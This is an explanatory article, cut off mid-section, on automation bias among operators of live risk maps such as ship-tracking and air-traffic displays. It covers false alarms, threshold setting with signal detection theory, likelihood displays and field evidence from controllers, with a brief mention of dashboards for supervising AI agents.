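# Automation bias on live risk maps: how operators respond to moving, risk-coloured dots

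## What a live risk map is and what its operator has to do

A live risk map shows tracked objects as moving dots, each coloured by an algorithm's estimate of how dangerous the object is. The objects may be aircraft, ships, vehicles, people or computer programs. An operator watches the map and decides whether to act on a dot, for instance by calling a ship on the radio or sending a patrol. The colours help because nobody can inspect every dot, but operators may come to rely on them instead of examining the evidence themselves. Psychologists have studied this tendency, called automation bias, since the 1990s.

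### One dot, from sensor to decision

Ship traffic is a good example because the data behind each dot are few and easy to read. Many ships carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS) transmitter, which broadcasts the ship's identity, position, speed and course. Surveillance centres combine these broadcasts with marine radar and cameras, as *Role and Integration of Image Processing Systems in Maritime Target Tracking* (Zardoua, 2022) describes.

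Detection comes first, and an error here is the hardest for the operator to catch. If a crew switches AIS off and no other sensor picks up the ship, the map has no dot for it, so the operator cannot find the error by studying the map. The operator needs a source that does not depend on the crew's cooperation. *Space-based Global Maritime Surveillance. Part II* (2020) therefore favours combining AIS with contacts from coastal radar or satellites.

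Software then joins successive detections into a track, which represents one object and its history. It can join them wrongly, for example when two ships pass close to each other and their identities swap. A person can often spot the error if the map shows the trail behind the dot and the time of the last report, because a ship cannot suddenly jump to a new position.

Next the algorithm computes a risk score. According to *Space-based Global Maritime Surveillance*, most research systems for ships learn the usual traffic patterns from past data and then pick out departures from them. Such a score measures how unusual a ship's behaviour is, and danger has to be inferred from that. A yacht race is unusual but harmless, while a smuggler who keeps to the shipping lane at normal speed will score low. The operator cannot recompute the score by eye but can bring in facts that the algorithm never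 had, such as a notice that the race was due to start at noon.

The system compares the score with a threshold to choose the dot's colour. If the threshold falls between two nearly equal scores, the ships get different colours, so the operator needs the number as well as the colour to recognise a borderline case. The operator then has to look at the dot, because a colour change has no effect unless someone notices it.

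After glancing at the map, the operator checks the risk score against the raw data, which includes the speed, course, identity and other readings the algorithm used to compute it. This is the operator's best chance to catch a wrong flag, if the display gives access to the readings. *MLOps with Microservices* (2025) lists what an investigator must be able to do in the maritime tool OCEAN GUARD: see positions on a map, tell vessels from fixed structures and unidentified objects, retrieve positions from different data sources, open an object's details, and inspect why the tool flagged it.

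The readings shown with a flag can be enough to explain it. *A Novel Evaluation Metric for Unsupervised Learning in AIS-Based Maritime Anomaly Detection* (2026) includes an interactive map, built from recorded traffic, on which clicking a flagged point opens its data. One ship off the east coast of the United States is labelled an "extreme anomaly" because its position jumped 74.09 km between consecutive reports. The data also show that the reports were 6,864 seconds apart, or about an hour and 54 minutes, and that the ship's declared speed was 20.20 knots. At that speed a ship covers about 71 km in that time, so the jump is roughly the distance any ship on a steady course would have travelled while no receiver picked up its signal.

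The silence itself is still odd, but it can come from poor coverage as well as from a crew that switched off its transmitter. The ship had to average 20.98 knots to cover the distance, slightly above its declared speed, so it had almost no time to stop or meet another vessel. An operator can downgrade the flag in under a minute by reading three numbers in that box, but may send a boat after reading only the colour and the stated reason.

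The operator then decides whether to act. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight of AI systems, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say that the capacity to intervene depends on enough understanding to recognise that action is needed and enough control to carry it out. They warn that oversight which gives people responsibility without agency creates only an illusion of human control. On a risk map, this would happen if an operator could see that a flag was wrong but could not cancel the patrol the system had already dispatched.

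### Where people use them

Air traffic controllers watch aircraft on a radar display while software warns of pairs that may come too close. Naval air defence crews judge whether the aircraft and missiles around a ship are a threat. Port officers look for suspicious patterns and possible collisions, and raise alerts. *Exploiting AIS Data for Intelligent Maritime Navigation* (2016) gives the Port of Singapore as an advanced case, where one system combines a vessel database, navigational data and cameras. Monitoring centres follow offenders who wear GPS tags, and remote supervisors follow driverless vehicles and step in when one needs help. Not every display in these fields colours its dots by a computed score, but the operator's job is similar.

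The newest use is supervising AI agents, programs that carry out many-step tasks with little human direction. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people must supervise agents while they run, because a review of the finished output misses errors and no test before release can list every sequence of actions an agent might take. An agent has no location, so designers have to invent one. *AgentGUI* (2026) draws running agents as workers at desks in a pixel-art office, and the operator can open each desk to see a feed of the agent's actions, a timeline and its console. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) proposes a dashboard for managing thousands of agents at once. The raw data for an agent are its feed and console, which take far longer to read than a ship's speed.

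### Right and wrong flags, right and wrong reliance

A flagged dot is one the system has coloured as dangerous. An object is either dangerous or not, and the system either flags it or does not, so four outcomes are possible.

| | The ship is smuggling | The ship is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **The dot turns red** | Hit | False alarm |
| **The dot stays green** | Miss | Correct silence |

These outcomes describe only the system, while automation bias describes what the person does with its output. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, the psychologists whose 1996 definition became the usual one, called it the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. Their definition concerns how somebody reached a decision, not whether it was right. An officer who sends a boat to every red dot without opening any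 of them to check shows automation bias even on a day when every red dot is a smuggler. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define the term more loosely, as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. This is useful for policy, but it doesn't clearly separate skipping a check from getting a bad result.

*Automation*, Skitka's report on five studies for NASA, defines two kinds of error that automation bias can produce when the system is wrong. An omission error happens when people fail to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. For example, a tanker has lost its engines and is drifting towards rocks, but its dot stays green because slow movement near the coast is normal there. The operator is looking from one red dot to the next and never sees that the tanker's track points at the shore. A commission error happens when people follow an automated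 directive or warning without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. An example would be sending a boat after the ship with the 74 km "jump" when the time gap is on the same screen. This definition covers both the officer who never opened the box and the officer who read it and trusted the red dot anyway. They need different remedies, because a clearer display may help the first officer without helping the second.

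Complacency is checking an automated system less often than the situation requires, so that its failures go unnoticed. An operator who used to open twenty green dots an hour and now opens two, because green dots have always turned out fine, may be complacent, though two checks could be enough if the map very rarely misses a risk. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena in which attention is central. According to the review, complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. A map operator who also answers the radio and writes the log works under these conditions for most of a shift.

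Over-reliance and under-reliance are broader terms. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, judged case by case. Parasuraman and Riley had earlier called these "misuse" and "disuse", and Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues note in *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001) that operators often commit both. On a map, an officer who has seen ten false alarms from fishing boats and dismisses a correct eleventh flag is under-relying on the system.

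Under-reliance, where people reject correct advice, can be more common than automation bias. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode the AI's advice in 30.5% of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. These figures depend on how often the advice was right. If most advice is correct, even somebody who overrides at random will mostly override correct advice. Testing whether people can spot the errors requires comparing the percentage of wrong advice they override with the percentage of correct advice they override.

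An operator can follow a wrong flag without showing automation bias. Suppose a GPS tag reports that its wearer has entered a forbidden street. The dot turns red, and the officer finds no second source of position, calls the wearer, gets no answer and sends a patrol. The wearer was asleep at home, and the signal had drifted. A tally of accepted errors would count this as over-reliance, but the officer looked for other evidence and none was available. If the display had also shown an error margin of 300 metres and the officer had ignored it, this would have been a commission error.

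Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this the difference between outcome-graded reliance, where a person is judged by whether the advice turned out to be right, and strategy-graded reliance, where they are judged by whether following it was the better policy given what they could know. They also argue that in most tasks where an AI advises a person, the person can't easily verify the advice, whatever explanation comes with it. If that holds for a given map, the fault lies in a display or sensor network that gives operators nothing to check against, and it is a mistake to blame them for automation bias.

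### Why the leftover job is hard

The operator's position predates AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) analysed it for chemical plants and flight decks. She argued that engineers automate whatever they can specify and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator is left to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over from automation requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time "may now be an inexperienced one", as she put it. Knowledge that is rarely used also becomes harder to recall quickly. The operator also lacks a running picture of the situation. Manual operators in process plants would come to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must suddenly take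 over from automation has no time to do this. Emergencies also tend to call for unusual actions, so they require more than average skill from an operator whose skill has faded.

Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happened. Automatic alarms are the standard answer, but she asked who would notice when the alarm failed. She also called it an impossible task to monitor a computer that makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough, since the operator has no clear grounds for overruling it.

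Bainbridge's argument applies to live risk maps. Without risk colours, an operator compared courses and speeds across the whole map all day, and so practised telling a worrying track from an ordinary one. Once the dots are coloured by risk, the operator mostly opens the red ones. If the scoring fails, the same person has to sort the entire map by hand, in a hurry and out of practice. This leads to Bainbridge's last irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

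Bainbridge's argument applies less strongly to live risk maps for two reasons. The dots move all the time and only the dangerous ones are rare, so the operator is seldom watching a source on which little happens. The "impossible task" also assumes that the operator has nothing to add to the computer's own inputs, but a port officer may know about the yacht race. Neither reason weakens the point about loss of practice. Bainbridge argues from examples and earlier studies, without a new experiment. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of cases, found that the ironies persisted even though technology had become faster and more reliable. It relied on published or reported cases and could not say how widespread the ironies were.

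### Where the evidence comes from

Very little of the research used a live risk map. Psychologists have run laboratory experiments with students, and simulator studies with professional pilots and air traffic controllers. Investigators have reconstructed accidents. Medical researchers have tested doctors who read images with computer aids, and in recent years many experiments have given people AI advice on one case at a time.

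The task in Skitka's first study was very different from monitoring a live risk map. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a small map. On the map, a single pink square moved from left to right past red and blue triangles. The triangles' colours indicated which button to press, not the level of danger. Of the 100 events that required a response, 78 were on the gauges. Half the participants had an automated aid that announced events and was sometimes wrong.

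The design is strong because Skitka told the participants with the aid that it could err and that their other instruments were always accurate. Anyone who followed a wrong message therefore had a reliable check within sight and did not use it. Operators of real maps rarely have a source they know to be accurate. A ship can broadcast a false identity and a GPS tag can drift, so an officer who does everything right may still be comparing one doubtful reading with another.

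## Setting the colour thresholds and living with false alarms

Before an operator sees a live risk map, somebody has to decide which risk scores turn a dot red. That choice affects how many red dots appear in a shift and how many of them are worth a patrol. No threshold eliminates errors, because some harmless ships score higher than some dangerous ones, but the threshold determines whether the errors are mostly misses or mostly false alarms.

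### Why some errors are unavoidable

Signal detection theory is the standard way to analyse this trade-off. It began in research on perception, such as how well a listener picks out one tone among others, and researchers later applied it to alarms. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) uses it to explain why controllers in the United States get so many unnecessary warnings.

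Suppose a port authority plots the risk scores of all the harmless vessels it saw last year. Most scores are low, but yacht races and broken transmitters produce some high ones. The plot for dangerous vessels sits further to the right but overlaps the first, because some smugglers sail normally. A score in the overlap could come from either kind of vessel.

Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. This makes the simplifying assumption that both are bell curves of the same width. At a d′ of 0 the score carries no information, and at 3 the curves overlap only in their tails. The threshold is a line drawn across both curves. Lowering it flags more of the dangerous vessels but also more of the harmless ones, and raising it flags fewer of both. Reducing misses and false alarms together requires a higher d′, which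 takes better sensors or a better algorithm.

A vendor can quickly halve the false alarms on a map by raising the threshold, without improving the product. A buyer also needs the miss rate from the same test to tell whether a new version is better.

### One shift with 1,000 vessels

If a shift sees 1,000 vessels and 10 of them are dangerous, the base rate is 1%. Suppose the designer picks a threshold that catches 90% of the dangerous vessels and flags 5% of the harmless ones. On an average shift, 9 dangerous vessels and about 50 of the 990 harmless ones turn red. The operator sees about 59 red dots, and only 15% of them are dangerous. Most red dots are false alarms, even with a false alarm rate of 5%, because there are 99 harmless vessels for every dangerous one.

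These two percentages also give d′. On a bell curve, the top 5% starts 1.645 standard deviations above the average, so the threshold is that far above the average harmless score. For 90% of the dangerous vessels to score above the threshold, it must be 1.282 standard deviations below their average score. The distance between the two averages, d′, is therefore 1.645 + 1.282, or about 2.93 standard deviations.

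The designer could keep the same algorithm but raise the threshold until it flags only 1% of the harmless vessels. The threshold would then be 2.326 standard deviations above the harmless average and 0.60 below the dangerous average, and it would catch about 73% of the dangerous vessels. The map would show about 17 red dots, 42% of them dangerous. The operator would make far fewer wasted checks, but nearly three dangerous vessels would appear green on each shift, compared with one under the lenient threshold.

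The designer can also use both thresholds and paint the dots between them amber.

| Colour | Vessels | Of these, dangerous | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | about 17 | 7.3 | 42% |
| **Amber** | about 41 | 1.7 | 4% |
| **Green** | about 942 | 1.0 | 0.1% |

The red and amber dots together are the same 58 that the lenient threshold flagged, so the extra colour does not flag any more dangerous vessels. It does show the operator which dots to check first. An operator with time to open 17 dots will find about seven dangerous vessels by opening the red ones. With only two colours, the operator would have to pick 17 at random from 58 red dots, and would find fewer than three.

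Real scores rarely follow neat bell curves, and nobody knows the catch rate as exactly as the example assumes. If a test contained 10 dangerous vessels and the map flagged 9, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from about 55% to nearly 100%. A port that has seen few smugglers can't estimate with much confidence how many its map will miss.

### What a miss costs and what a false alarm costs

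The choice between the thresholds depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that a particular vessel is dangerous, C_miss the cost of leaving a dangerous vessel unflagged, and C_FA the cost of flagging a harmless one. Correct outcomes count as costing nothing. Leaving the dot green then has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

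p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_FA

Adding p × C_FA to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the rule:

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If missing a smuggler is 19 times as bad as wasting a patrol, the port should send a patrol whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1/20, or 5%. In the example, the red group is above this cut-off at 42%, and the amber group is just below it at 4%. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the cut-off falls to 1% and the port should send patrols to the amber dots too. Sending patrols to the green dots as a group would make sense only if a miss were more than about 940 times as bad as a wasted patrol.

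The same rule can be used to work out how much worse a designer has implicitly assumed a miss to be than a false alarm. Before looking at a vessel's score, the odds that it is dangerous are 10 to 990. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the height of the dangerous curve at the vessel's score divided by the height of the harmless curve, gives the odds at that score. At the lenient threshold the likelihood ratio is about 1.7, so the odds become roughly 1 to 58, and the threshold is right only if a miss is about 58 times as bad as a false alarm. At the strict threshold the likelihood ratio is 12.5, so the odds are about 1 to 8, and a miss should be about 8 times as bad. A port that considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm ought to choose a threshold between the two.

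The consequences of an error also differ from vessel to vessel. Missing a problem on a loaded tanker could be far worse than missing one on a dinghy, so the rule gives the tanker a lower threshold. A map that applies one threshold to every vessel's probability of danger will flag tankers too late or dinghies too readily.

The base rate matters as much as the costs. In the next table, d′ stays at 2.93 and the cost ratio at 58, and only the number of dangerous vessels among the 1,000 changes.

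| Dangerous vessels | If nobody moves the threshold | If the designer resets it by the cost rule |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 51 red dots, 2% dangerous | 8 red dots, 8% dangerous; catches 69% of the danger |
| **10** | 58 red dots, 15% dangerous | no change; catches 90% |
| **100** | 135 red dots, 67% dangerous | 282 red dots, 35% dangerous; catches 98% |

The top row shows what happens when a port buys a map tuned in smuggling-heavy waters and installs it on a quiet coast. The map works exactly as before, but only about one red dot in 56 marks a dangerous vessel. In the bottom row, where danger is common, resetting the threshold lowers the predictive value from 67% to 35%. This is because a vessel with a middling score is quite likely to be dangerous in those waters, so flagging it is worth the extra false alarms.

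The rule requires a probability, not a score for how unusual a ship's behaviour is, so the designer has to work out from past cases what share of vessels at each score turned out to be dangerous. The designer also has to decide what a flag triggers. If it only prompts the operator to open the dot, a false alarm takes a minute or so to check and the threshold can be low. If it dispatches a boat, the threshold should be much higher.

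Allendoerfer and colleagues explain that the designers of air traffic control alerts chose a low threshold because a miss can end in a collision, while a false alarm may mean an unneeded descent. The designers also had to choose how far ahead the software projects each aircraft's path. It raises an alert if the projected distance between two aircraft falls below the required minimum. With a short look-ahead, the alerts are correct but leave the controller too little time. Looking further ahead produces alerts about conflicts that would have resolved themselves, for instance because one pilot already plans to turn in 12 seconds and the software has no access to the flight plan. A risk map that predicts groundings or collisions has the same problem, because waiting for more evidence lowers the false alarm rate but uses up time that the patrol boat may need.

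### Two colours or several

An operator who gets many false alarms from a binary display can do little except ignore some flags or check them all. Wiczorek and Manzey point out that ignoring flags harms safety, while checking them all harms productivity. Likelihood alarm displays are meant to avoid that choice by using three or more levels to show how likely an alarm is to be real, as the red and amber dots do in the example.

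Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested the idea in 1988. Their participants did a tracking task while watching four numbers and judging whether these came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. A simulated monitoring system alerted them to the likelihood of a signal. The automated monitor could improve performance on both tasks, and the likelihood displays could help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their load. As with a risk map, participants could check the raw information themselves, though four numbers are much easier to watch than a harbour full of ships.

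Later experiments compared likelihood alarms directly with binary ones. Wiczorek and Manzey gave people two tasks at once and varied whether they could check an alert against the raw data. Access to raw data can make people less likely to ignore alarms, but each check takes attention away from the other task. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey report that in earlier research, three-stage systems did better than binary systems with a lenient threshold, because people responded differently to each stage and told true alerts from false ones more accurately.

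They also thought a fourth stage might be wasted, because people may treat the two lower stages alike and the two upper stages alike, which reduces four colours to two. On a map, officers would then open every orange and red dot and no yellow or green ones. A designer can check for this pattern in the log of opened dots and remove a colour that makes no difference to what officers do.

Colcombe's dissertation is less favourable to the approach. Its four experiments compared two-stage with three-stage alerts on a cockpit display of traffic, which plots moving aircraft and so is closer to a live risk map than most laboratory tasks. Participants also had to do a tracking task or a working-memory task, and they did it worse when there were more false alarms. The likelihood alerts did not offset the harm from the lower threshold. A designer should therefore not assume that a port can flag as many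 vessels as it likes so long as the doubtful ones are amber. In the 1,000-vessel example, 41 of the 58 flagged dots are amber, and an operator who opens all of them saves no time.

People can also make poor use of good information about likelihood. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* tested an aid with a d′ of 3, almost the same as the map in the example, which gave a yes-or-no judgement and an estimate of its certainty. The researchers compared the results with mathematical models of how a person might combine the aid's judgement with their own. People did about as badly as the least efficient models, and used the aid much less efficiently than pairs of people used each other's judgements, mainly because they gave the aid too little weight. The aid's estimate of certainty was on the screen throughout, so showing likelihood is not enough to make people use it well. Displays that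 give confidence as a number are discussed again under the measures against over-reliance.

### What a colour band hides

Vessels shown in the same colour can have very different chances of being dangerous. In the example, a vessel exactly on the strict threshold has an 11% chance, while one whose score is 4 standard deviations above the harmless average has a 94% chance, and both appear as red dots. The 42% figure describes the red dots as a group and may be badly wrong for any one of them.

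The line between a real alert and a false alarm may be partly arbitrary. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, examined tests of the Conflict Probe, a tool that warns American controllers of possible conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. Under the strict definition, two aircraft are in conflict if they come within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. A pair that passes 5.1 miles apart at the same height is not in conflict, so an alert about it is a false alarm, although many controllers would want to watch it. In tests on recorded traffic from the Washington control centre, the best predictive value rose from 20% to 35% when engineers counted near-conflicts as partly real. False alarms on a ship map may likewise include vessels that did nothing illegal but that an officer was glad to have checked.

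Colour can also hide the differences between how likely a danger is, how bad it would be and how soon it will happen. Allendoerfer and colleagues recommend making alerts more obvious as a situation becomes more urgent, while a likelihood display makes them more obvious as the alarm becomes more credible. A tanker that will almost certainly reach the rocks in three hours and a ferry with a one-in-ten chance of hitting a yacht in two minutes might both be amber. An officer who has learned that amber means "probably nothing" will respond to the ferry too late.

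The colour also does not show how good the data were. Two vessels can have the same score even though one has reported its position every ten seconds and the other has not reported for an hour.

When a score hovers near a threshold, small errors in the data make the dot flicker. If a man with a GPS tag lives 30 metres from a street he must not enter, and his recorded position drifts by 50 metres, his dot can switch between red and green all evening while he sits at home. Air traffic alerts have the same problem. According to Allendoerfer and colleagues, noise in the radar data can make a borderline alert start, stop after a few updates and start again later. In their data from en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, 31% of conflict alerts lasted for a single radar update, or 12 seconds at most. Around airports, 36% lasted 15 seconds or less. A controller needs at least 20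 seconds to recognise an alert, give an instruction and have the aircraft respond, so these alerts ended before any response to them could take effect. Either the controller had already acted or the problem went away by itself.

The usual engineering remedy is hysteresis, which means using a higher score to turn a dot red than to turn it back. If a dot becomes red at 70 and stays red until its score drops below 60, a score that wanders between 68 and 72 produces one colour change. The drawback is that some dots stay red after the danger has passed. A designer can instead require several high scores in a row, which suppresses brief errors but delays every genuine flag. The Conflict Probe makes a similar trade-off. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin (2025) report in *Signal Design Handbook* that it holds back an alert until the system reaches a set level of certainty. Steadier colours also help because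 an operator can easily overlook a colour change that lasts only a few seconds.

### Complying with a flag and relying on silence

The cost rule treats each false alarm as a separate expense, such as a wasted patrol, but false alarms may also affect how the operator responds to the next flag. In the "cry wolf" effect, people who have had many false alarms respond slowly to a true one, ignore it, or switch the alarm off. If a map causes this, more smugglers can go undetected under a lenient threshold than under a strict one, even though the lenient threshold flags more of them.

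Researchers study the effect using Joachim Meyer's 2001 distinction between compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting when the system gives a signal, such as sending a boat to a red dot. Reliance, in this narrower sense, is taking no action when the system is silent, such as leaving green dots unopened. The obvious prediction is that false alarms reduce compliance while misses reduce reliance on silence. On the example map with the lenient threshold, where 85% of red dots are harmless, officers would then become slow to answer red dots but would still leave green dots alone.

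Experiments disagree about whether compliance and reliance are fully separate. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin's review of the evidence reports that James Bliss's studies fit the prediction, but that studies by Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and others found that false alarms and misses each reduced both compliance and reliance. False alarms may reduce reliance because an operator who has chased ten harmless fishing boats concludes that the system is poor in general and starts checking green dots as well.

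Distrust can also spread from one signal to others. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin describe a series of experiments in which participants received eight signals, only one of which made errors. They quickly lost trust in the other seven, though these remained perfectly reliable. Many maps colour dots by several rules, such as one for gaps in AIS transmission and another for collision courses. A badly tuned rule about gaps could therefore lead officers to neglect correct collision warnings.

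It is also unclear whether false alarms do more harm than misses. Rein and colleagues calculated effect sizes from two experiments, expressing the difference between people with an aid and people without one in standard deviations. In a 2006 experiment by Dixon and Wickens, pilots and students operated simulated drones with an aid that was right 64% of the time. Performance on two measures was 0.78 and 0.42 standard deviations worse than with no aid when the aid's errors were mostly false alarms, and 0.43 and 0.68 worse when they were mostly misses. Overall, the two kinds of error did similar harm.

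In a 2007 experiment by Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley, students flew a simulated aircraft with an aid that was right 60% of the time. They did more than 2 standard deviations worse than unaided on both measures when the aid was prone to false alarms. When it was prone to misses, they did 1.01 standard deviations worse on one measure and 0.37 better on the other. This is limited evidence against the lenient threshold in the 1,000-vessel example, because the aid raised an alarm on 80% of the occasions when nothing was wrong, whereas the threshold flags only 5% of safe vessels. Most of the threshold's flags are still wrong because danger is so rare, but they cover only a small share of the dots on the map.

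Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, reached the opposite conclusion using a cockpit traffic display. An alerting system that produced four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on the other task, and they concluded that miss-prone systems do enough harm to justify more false alarms. In Colcombe's dissertation, however, more false alarms harmed performance on the other task. This conflict is a reason not to base a threshold on a general rule about which error is worse. A port can measure how quickly its own officers respond to red dots and adjust the threshold if they slow down.

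### Is there a minimum reliability?

Designers often want a single figure for how accurate an aid must be to be worth having. The best-known is 70%, from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon. They collected 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and without one, and scored each by whether the aid significantly helped, significantly harmed or made no significant difference. They then fitted a line relating these scores to reliability, the percentage of the aid's outputs that were right. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70%. Rein and colleagues give the 95% confidence interval as 63% to 77%.

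Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis for the Federal Aviation Administration with a more careful method, and their result weakens the case for a fixed cut-off. They used effect sizes instead of just recording whether an aid helped or harmed, and they excluded studies that lacked a proper comparison with unaided work. That left 34 comparisons from 12 studies. More reliable aids tended to help more, but reliability accounted for only 24% of the variation in benefit. The estimated crossover was 65%, with a confidence interval from 39% to 72%.

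Even that wide interval depends on two of the 12 studies, the ones by Dixon, Wickens and colleagues described above. They were the only ones to find that an aid made people worse, and Rein and colleagues say a crossover would be impossible to estimate without them. Only one of the 12 studies was about air traffic control, and most used participants who were not experts in the task. Rein and colleagues suspect that non-experts have more to gain from a mediocre aid than professionals, who already perform well and may find even an 80% or 90% reliable aid intrusive. Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time and found that the two more reliable ones improved people's ability to tell signals from noise. This fits the general trend but doesn't show how reliable an aid must be before it starts to help.

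A more basic objection for live risk maps is that, when danger is rare, "reliability" depends heavily on which cases are counted. In the 1,000-vessel example, the lenient threshold gives the right colour to 9 dangerous vessels and about 940 harmless ones, so the map is 95% reliable. If we leave out the harmless vessels shown in green, which nobody would have worried about anyway, the map is right in 9 cases out of 59.5, or 15%. A useless map that never flagged anything would be 99% reliable on the usual count.

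Rein and colleagues met the same difficulty when they tested an improved Conflict Probe on recorded flights from the Chicago centre, which engineers had shifted in time to create conflicts. The probe caught 98.9% of conflicts and raised a false alarm for 5.3% of the pairs that were not in conflict. Those figures imply a d′ of about 3.9, well above that of the map in the example. The probe's reliability was 95% if all the correct silences counted and 24% if none did, so it was either far above the 70% line or far below it. Its predictive value was 24.5%, which means about three in four alerts were false. The predictive value was this low because few pairs were in conflict, only about 1.7% judging by these figures.

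Rein and colleagues think predictive value is the easiest measure to explain to controllers, since it is the number of false alerts for every true one. It would also tell a port officer more than reliability does. But in the 12 studies it was not consistently related to how much an aid helped, so they provide no basis for setting a minimum predictive value either.

### False alerts in working control rooms

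Air traffic controllers' records give a better idea of the long-term effects of false alarms than laboratory studies do. Controllers have worked with false alerts for years, whereas laboratory participants use an alarm for an hour or two and have little at stake.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar tracks to determine whether each of 497 conflict alerts at five American facilities was true, whether an aircraft changed course in response, and how quickly. False alerts made up 47% of the total. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or delayed responses to true ones, which suggests that controllers had not learned to ignore the warnings. Controllers often acted before the alert appeared. With only five facilities, the comparison could have missed a modest effect, but a strong one should have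 been visible.

Allendoerfer and colleagues also used voice recordings, matching 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings with what controllers said to pilots and each other at the time. Controllers made no response to 62% of the conflict alerts in en route centres and 44% of those around airports. This does not necessarily mean that false alarms had taught them to ignore alerts. None of the alerts led to an operational error, the official term for a loss of required separation, and many involved flights whose movements the controllers had arranged beforehand, such as military exercises. When controllers did respond to a conflict, they responded before the alert in 67% of cases.

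Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 81–87% of the conflict alerts were nuisances, meaning they were valid under the software's rules but gave the controller no useful information. This category is broader than false alarms, because an alert about a real conflict is also a nuisance if the controller is already telling the pilot to turn or another controller is responsible for the aircraft. A later paper by the same team, *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), gives estimates of 62% and 44%, which are the shares of alerts that received no response. Neither set of figures contradicts the 47% that Wickens and colleagues found, because they measure different things. Anybody comparing the "false alarm rates" of two risk maps first needs to ask whether a correct flag that told the officer nothing new counts as false.

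Some systems do much worse. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers 11 months of alerts from a control system for upper airspace in West Africa. Experts judged 313 of the system's 315 conflict alerts to be false. The alerts interrupted controllers only about once a day, but a controller who had never seen a true alert would have had good reason to expect the next one to be false.

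Accident records are less reassuring than the two American field studies. Allendoerfer and colleagues began their work after a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna in early 2006, in which the controllers seemed not to have noticed an alert or not to have responded properly. The National Transportation Safety Board had by then listed 11 investigations from 2002 to 2006 with the same finding. In an earlier case, investigators found that somebody had muffled the speaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape. These cases can't show how often controllers neglect alerts, because investigators look only where something has gone wrong. A controller may also miss an alert for reasons unrelated to false alarms. The field studies covered only a few hundred alerts from ordinary working days, so they were unlikely to include a failure that happens once in many thousands of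 alerts.

Whether the field results apply to a live risk map depends on how its operator works. Controllers scan all their traffic and resolve many conflicts before any warning, so when they ignore an alert, they have often already dealt with the conflict. A port officer who looks only at red dots has no independent view of the traffic. If that officer starts to ignore red dots, there may be nobody else watching those vessels.

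Allendoerfer and colleagues recommend giving controllers a better way to silence alerts, modelled on a snooze button. An alert the controller dismisses comes back automatically if the situation meets further criteria. On a ship map, an officer who recognised the yacht race could dismiss all its dots at once, and a dot would turn red again if its yacht left the course and headed for the shipping lane.

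## Drawing the dots so that changes are noticed

When a ship's risk score crosses the threshold, its dot turns red on a screen that may show fifty other dots, and an officer reading a message may overlook the change. Researchers have tested several ways of making changes noticeable on radar-like displays, mostly in simulations of air traffic control and naval air defence.

### Why a lone red dot stands out, and when it doesn't

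People find a single red dot among forty motionless green ones almost at once, and doubling the number of green dots barely slows them down. The visual system registers simple features such as colour across the whole scene before attention focuses on any one object, so people notice the odd dot without searching for it. Psychologists call this pop-out, and Anne Treisman's laboratory experiments around 1980 made it a standard finding.

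A live map often lacks the conditions for pop-out. If a dozen dots are already red, a thirteenth does not stand out by its colour. To find the red dot that is also heading for the shore, an officer has to combine colour with direction, which usually means inspecting the red dots one by one. Constant movement also makes changes harder to notice, because the flicker that normally draws the eye to a sudden change competes with flicker from all the other moving dots.

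Colour is also harder to see away from the centre of gaze, because the cells in the eye that respond to colour are sparser there. *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications* (Imbert, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2014) cites a French standard that puts the comfortable limit for colour at 15 degrees from the centre of gaze. For someone sitting 70 cm from the screen, that is a circle with a radius of about 19 cm, and large parts of a controller's radar screen lie outside it. People see green very badly at 30 degrees, but they can still easily distinguish yellow well out in the periphery.

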